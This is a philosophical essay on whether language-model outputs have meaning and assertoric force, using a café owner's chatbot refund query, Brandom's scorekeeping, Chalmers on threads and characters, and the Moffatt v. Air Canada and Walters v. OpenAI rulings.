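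Suppose a network is tested on addition modulo 113 for every pair of inputs and gets them all right. The sceptic can't say that it computes a function that differs from this one on some untried pair, because no pair is untried. If its settings stay fixed and the hardware works, it will give the same answers tomorrow.

The complete table doesn't show how the network gets its answers. The network could have memorised all 12,769 of them. Queloz and Beckmann describe a network that at first memorised its training examples. After a researcher left it training during a vacation, it could also answer examples it had never seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how a network of this kind adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so a sum that goes past a full turn starts again from zero. It does this on several circles, with the numbers going around each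 at a different rate, and combines the results.

The table also doesn't determine what the numerals stand for. Suppose every numeral in the network's language stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then "68" stands for 23, "57" for 1 and "12" for 24, so "68 + 57 = 12" means that 23 plus 1 is 24. That is true, and so is every other sentence in the table under this interpretation. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by any whole number from 2 to 112 works as well as doubling, so there are 111 such unusual interpretations on which every answer is still correct. The network's workings don't single out the usual interpretation either, since a circle that turns twice as fast has 1 where the slower circle has 2.

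We could even take each numeral to stand for turning a wheel by that many 113ths of a full turn, and '+' to mean "followed by". A turn of 68/113 followed by a turn of 57/113 leaves the wheel in the same position as a turn of 12/113.

People rule out such interpretations of their own numerals partly by counting things. Someone who uses "68" to mean 23 will bring 23 apples when asked for 68. A network that has only received pairs of numerals doesn't count things, so nothing in its idiolect seems to make "68" stand for 68. The numeral does stand for 68 in the output as its makers read it, because they use it that way. A chatbot's use of numerals gives more grounds for ruling out such interpretations than the small network's does, since the chatbot connects numerals with words such as "dozen" and "pair" and may count the apples in a photograph.

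The finite case therefore removes the sceptic's hidden exceptions but not every question about meaning. For ordinary addition, both difficulties arise at once.

### Translating a model's reasoning

In a model's idiolect, '+' usually means what it means in public notation. But models sometimes use words in non-standard ways in the text they write before an answer, so idiolect and public usage can differ there. Training that rewards only the final answer puts little pressure on the model to keep to ordinary usage in that text.

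Suppose a model working on the café order writes "fold 68 57, get 125", and in other problems it also writes "fold" where we would expect "plus". The text is odd as English because "fold" doesn't mean *add*. Someone who wants to follow the reasoning needs a translation of the model's idiolect, such as "'Fold' means addition here."

For Horwich, this is true if the law that governs our use of "plus" also best explains the model's use of "fold". For Field, it is true if "plus" is the best translation for the reader's purposes, such as finding out where a calculation went wrong. Sellars's account is harder to apply because nobody corrects the model's use of "fold", so the word may follow a regular pattern without being subject to any rule. The model resembles Kripke's castaway, who can still count as following rules if we apply our own tests to him.

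A model's earlier text is part of its input as it writes, so an engineer can stop it, change a word and let it continue, which we can't easily do with a castaway. If "fold" means addition, replacing it with "plus" should make little difference, while replacing it with "times" should send the model towards 3876 or make it flag a mistake. If neither change affects anything, the word may play no part in reaching the answer. The zeros that Qwen3-32B wrote for 55900 + 40560 seem to have played no part in reaching its answer, so there would be little point in looking for a hidden meaning that made them correct.

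A test can succeed without deciding between two translations. For example, "fold" might mean *add* or *add and don't check the result*. If both translations would lead us to expect exactly the same text from the model, Field can say that no further fact makes one of them right. But if the model writes "fold" only when it goes on without checking, and "plus" when it checks, the longer translation is better, because a reader who used the shorter one would get the arithmetic right but miss that the model hadn't checked the sum.

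## What an output commits anyone to

A reader can work out that "fold 68 57, get 125" means that 68 plus 57 is 125 without knowing whether anyone is answerable for that claim. Philosophers distinguish the content of an utterance, roughly what it means, from its force, what a speaker does with it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of somebody who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, but nobody has asserted it. So philosophers who agree that a model's outputs have content can still disagree about whether anyone asserts them.

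Outputs at least appear to differ in force. Users complain that a model is "hallucinating" if it invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not if they asked for a short story about a trial. Williams and Bayne point out that this complaint presupposes that only some outputs present things as facts.

### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's work, holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, quotes a 1994 passage in which Brandom calls commitment a social status that exists because members of a community treat one another as having it. In this respect a commitment is a little like a debt, which a person can owe without feeling that she does.

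Suppose Jones asserts that 68 + 57 is 125. He is then committed to what follows from it, for instance that 125 − 57 is 68, and others may ask him for his reasons. If he has good reasons, he is also entitled to the claim. People who hear him may repeat it and refer anyone who challenges them back to him, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic buck-passing.

Brandom calls the way people keep track of all this scorekeeping. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe it as recording and updating one another's commitments and entitlements. Someone who asserts that an apple is green all over and that it is red all over is committed to both claims, but because they are incompatible, she isn't entitled to either until she gives one up. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, adds that the way she repairs or withdraws a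 claim also binds her.

Now suppose the café owner's 125 apples arrive and thirty are bruised. She asks the chatbot on the wholesaler's website how long she has to claim a refund, and the output gives 30 days. She objects that the wholesaler's terms page gives 7. The next output contains an apology and gives 7 days. The following morning she opens a new conversation, asks the same question and gets 30 days again. If we keep score as though a single speaker had produced all this, we get:

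| What happens | Commitment | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| The first output gives 30 days | 30 days | Presumed, as it would be for a clerk |
| She cites the terms page | 30 days | In doubt until somebody answers her |
| The second output gives 7 days | 7 days; 30 withdrawn | Supported by the terms page |
| A new conversation gives 30 days | 30 days again | None, unless the terms have changed |

Customers would stop trusting a clerk who did this, and would expect an explanation. But the last row assumes that the score carries over from the old conversation to the new one. If the new conversation starts with a clean score, its output doesn't contradict anything. Which of these is right depends on whose score it is.

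### Candidates for the holder

The philosopher David Chalmers has asked a closely related question about who or what users are talking to. In the abstract of a talk, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, answers that they are talking to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the options that Chalmers considers:

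- The model itself is a set of numbers, which does nothing until a computer runs it.
- A particular piece of hardware won't do, because providers spread each conversation over several machines that also handle other people's.
- A virtual instance is a running copy of the model that survives changes of hardware. But a provider can switch models in mid-conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.
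- A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before.

Chalmers chooses the thread and compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which one person's work self and home self share a body but no memories.

If threads hold commitments, the wholesaler's chatbot never contradicted itself overnight, because the café owner dealt with two threads and each has its own score. This doesn't help her, since the second thread never made the earlier retraction and the first faces no consequences once she closes the window. But Chalmers's view doesn't require threads to have commitments. He says they have quasi-beliefs, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and he accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too.

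Congdon doubts that threads have clear boundaries. Engineers could in principle alternate between two models from one piece of a word to the next, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He adds that a single instruction can turn a helpful assistant into a villain whose quasi-beliefs are the reverse of the assistant's. The character therefore looks like a better candidate than the thread. The wholesaler might call its chatbot Ada and give it the same manner in every conversation, so that customers say "Ada told me 30 days." Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* against Jonathan Birch's view that such characters are only projections in the user's mind. If Ada is a single entity across conversations, it did contradict itself. But if the wholesaler replaced Ada with "Max," Ada's bad record would disappear.

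The model as a whole seems a worse candidate for holding these commitments, because on the same day it may write speeches for and against the same proposal for different users. A scorekeeper who counted everything in these speeches as the model's own claims would find it entitled to very few of them.

The company lasts from one conversation to the next, has money and a reputation, and sets the refund rule, so perhaps it asserts things through its chatbot. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who in 2013 described a father making a request through his eight-year-old daughter by sending her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots have no one in the father's position. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Chad, nobody at the developer has decided to tell her anything.

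The objection is weaker for refunds, because the wholesaler put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own rules. The wholesaler could also agree in advance to honour anything the chatbot outputs, as a shop might agree to honour whatever price its till shows. Without such an agreement, it is less clear whether the wholesaler has asserted that customers have 30 days, since nobody there believes they do or chose those words.

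A user who repeats an output as fact commits herself to it. If the café owner tells her business partner that they have 30 days, she has asserted it, whether or not the chatbot did. She will want to refer her partner's doubts back to the chatbot, but Schlangen worries that people in her position find themselves "holding the buck". In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer called Lee whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that an AI system had made up. The system had no law licence to lose, but Lee had to answer for the citation because she put it before a court without finding and reading the case.

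### Whether an AI system can assert

The chatbot could still assert something on its own account. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) requires that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, though fine-tuning for correctness may enable it to pass.

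As Williams and Bayne explain, a system can be sanctioned in Butlin and Viebahn's sense only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. We can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings during training may make it sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, which would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something.

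Butlin and Viebahn defend the condition about interests with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. This seems right, but the thermometer's lack of interests may not be the reason. It also can't defend a reading, draw a conclusion from it or take it back. Chatbots do all three to some extent, so the example is weaker evidence about them than Butlin and Viebahn need.

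Williams and Bayne take the mixed result to suggest that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when somebody asks what she did today. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any strong sense either. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had already objected to partial speech acts, arguing that promising and betting are not matters of degree. Williams and Bayne's view works well for abilities, which children acquire bit by bit, but less well for commitments. The café owner wants to know whether she can hold anyone to the 30 days, and being told "partly" doesn't help her much.

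Another response is to change the concept of assertion. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever suggest abstracting from human speakers until we reach a concept that machines can satisfy. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would first have to produce this concept and show that it is better than existing ones. Neri Marsili instead allows for several conceptions of assertoric force, which outputs satisfy to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't.

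### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible agents. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output when somebody objects. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norm applies to her, treats her claims as her own and accepts the consequences if they are wrong. He thinks current models are norm-sensitive but not at all norm-responsible. He calls their outputs "commitment-apt", meaning they can serve as claims in a discussion, but he attributes any commitments to the developers, deployers and users.

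Part of Leighton's evidence is that a model may accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in a new conversation, as the wholesaler's chatbot did. This shows little by itself, because a clerk with amnesia who told customers every morning that they had 30 days would still be asserting it each time. Leighton has a better argument about chatbots that can look up earlier conversations. He argues that finding yesterday's retraction isn't the same as owning it, because someone who owned it would feel bound either to keep to it or to explain why she had changed her mind.

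We can at least look for outward signs of this. Suppose the chatbot began the second conversation by correcting the 30-day figure it had given the day before, and kept to 7 days from then on. It would appear to meet Leighton's requirement that a system identify earlier reasoning as its own and reconcile it with what it now outputs. Leighton could still call this only a more elaborate kind of sensitivity, since he thinks ownership requires self-consciousness. But if this behaviour wouldn't count as evidence of ownership, the overnight repetition isn't good evidence against ownership.

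Arai and Tsugawa are more hopeful. They think models that learn only from text fit Brandom's theory well, because he explains meaning through inferences and social norms rather than a prior relation between words and things. They treat a human rater's unfavourable judgement during training as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and conclude that people and models settle together which outputs are correct. They leave open whether models are rational in the way Brandom requires, and whether anything in them distinguishes assertion from other speech acts.

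But these sanctions may have nothing to do with the claim at issue. Raters who had never seen the wholesaler's terms might prefer the friendlier answer of 30 days, but their preference wouldn't make it the rule. Arai and Tsugawa themselves observe that a model would probably describe apples as rainbow-coloured if its training text did. The raters also did their work before the café owner asked her question, so they weren't holding anyone to the answer she got.

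*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that the argument relies on Brandom's rejection of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. Regularism leaves no room for a difference between what people do and what they ought to do. According to the article, models only simulate assertion because they conform to regularities about which words follow which, not to rules of inference. Adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something, whereas training only calibrates a model. Sambrotta calls the models' outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but no agent undertakes the commitments.

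The objection to regularism is a good one but, like the sceptic's argument about quus, it applies to people too. Human habits don't amount to commitments either. Brandom explains a speaker's commitments by how other people treat her, not by something inside her. So on his theory, a description of how a model learned to produce text can't show that it has no commitments. We would also have to look at how people treat it, and at whether treating it that way has any consequences.

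### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a dispute much like the café owner's. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the chatbot's output, which the law firm Lerners quotes, he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date of his ticket. The output also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, but Moffatt didn't open it. Air Canada's staff later told him that he couldn't have the discount.

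Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* quotes the tribunal's comment that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal also said customers need not check one part of a website against another. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the legal ground as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares.

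The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything, and its reasoning would apply equally well to a misprinted timetable. The output remained false after the decision because the airline's rules still excluded late applications. Moffatt got his money because he had reasonably relied on a false statement of those rules.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the output falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. The court held, among other things, that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as a statement of actual fact, because OpenAI had warned about errors and the journalist had reasons of their own to doubt it. The court also found that Walters had shown neither fault by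 OpenAI nor damage to himself.

The court's point about the reader concerns the output's force, meaning how a reader should have taken it. The parties disputed this, but not that the output was about Walters or that it was false. The setting helps explain why the two cases ended differently. Moffatt asked an airline's own chatbot about the airline's fares, while the journalist used a general-purpose system that came with warnings.

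Neither case settles whether a machine can assert, because liability and assertion can each occur without the other. A friend who misremembers the wholesaler's terms over coffee has asserted something false, but she is very unlikely to owe the café owner damages. The manufacturer of a faulty thermometer may have to pay for a spoiled delivery, although neither the manufacturer nor the thermometer asserted that the van was cold.

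### Whether a commitment needs someone to blame

If a commitment is a status that other people confer, a model, a thread or a character could acquire one without changing internally. People would only have to treat it as committed, as the café owner starts to do when she objects to the first output. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* holds that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots in any other way. It says we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots' outputs are real speech, and it favours the first option.

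Conferring a status is easy, however, and may have no effect. Schlangen says that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences. He allows that users may abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers and that developers may retrain it, but he calls this accountability "only in aggregate". It doesn't get an individual customer a refund for bruised apples. So even if statuses come entirely from other people, the café owner has good reason to confer this one on the wholesaler, which can pay her.

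Alternatively, a commitment may need an agent who can accept blame. Companies complicate a strict version of this view, since a wholesaler feels no guilt and yet we hold it to its terms. Schlangen answers that a company's responsibility rests in the end on human beings, such as its chief executive. Responsibility for a chatbot could also rest on human beings, but only if somebody agreed to answer for it, and he thinks no chief executive seems willing.

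On this view, current chatbots assert nothing by themselves. An output that nobody adopts can be true or false, like the sentence in the microphone test, but no one has vouched for it. Users can still learn from it, as they do from a thermometer, if they check it or have evidence that similar outputs are usually right, but they can't take anyone's word for it. This hardly matters if they want to know the capital of Chad, which they can look up in an atlas. It matters more for a refund, because the café owner wants the answer to bind the wholesaler, and a chatbot's good record on other questions doesn't make it binding.

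The same goes for statements about meaning. A teacher who copies the output "'+' means addition" onto a worksheet commits herself to 125 being the correct answer to 68 + 57. If a pupil asks her why, she can point to how people use the sign. She can't simply refer him to the chatbot unless someone is prepared to take responsibility for what it produces.
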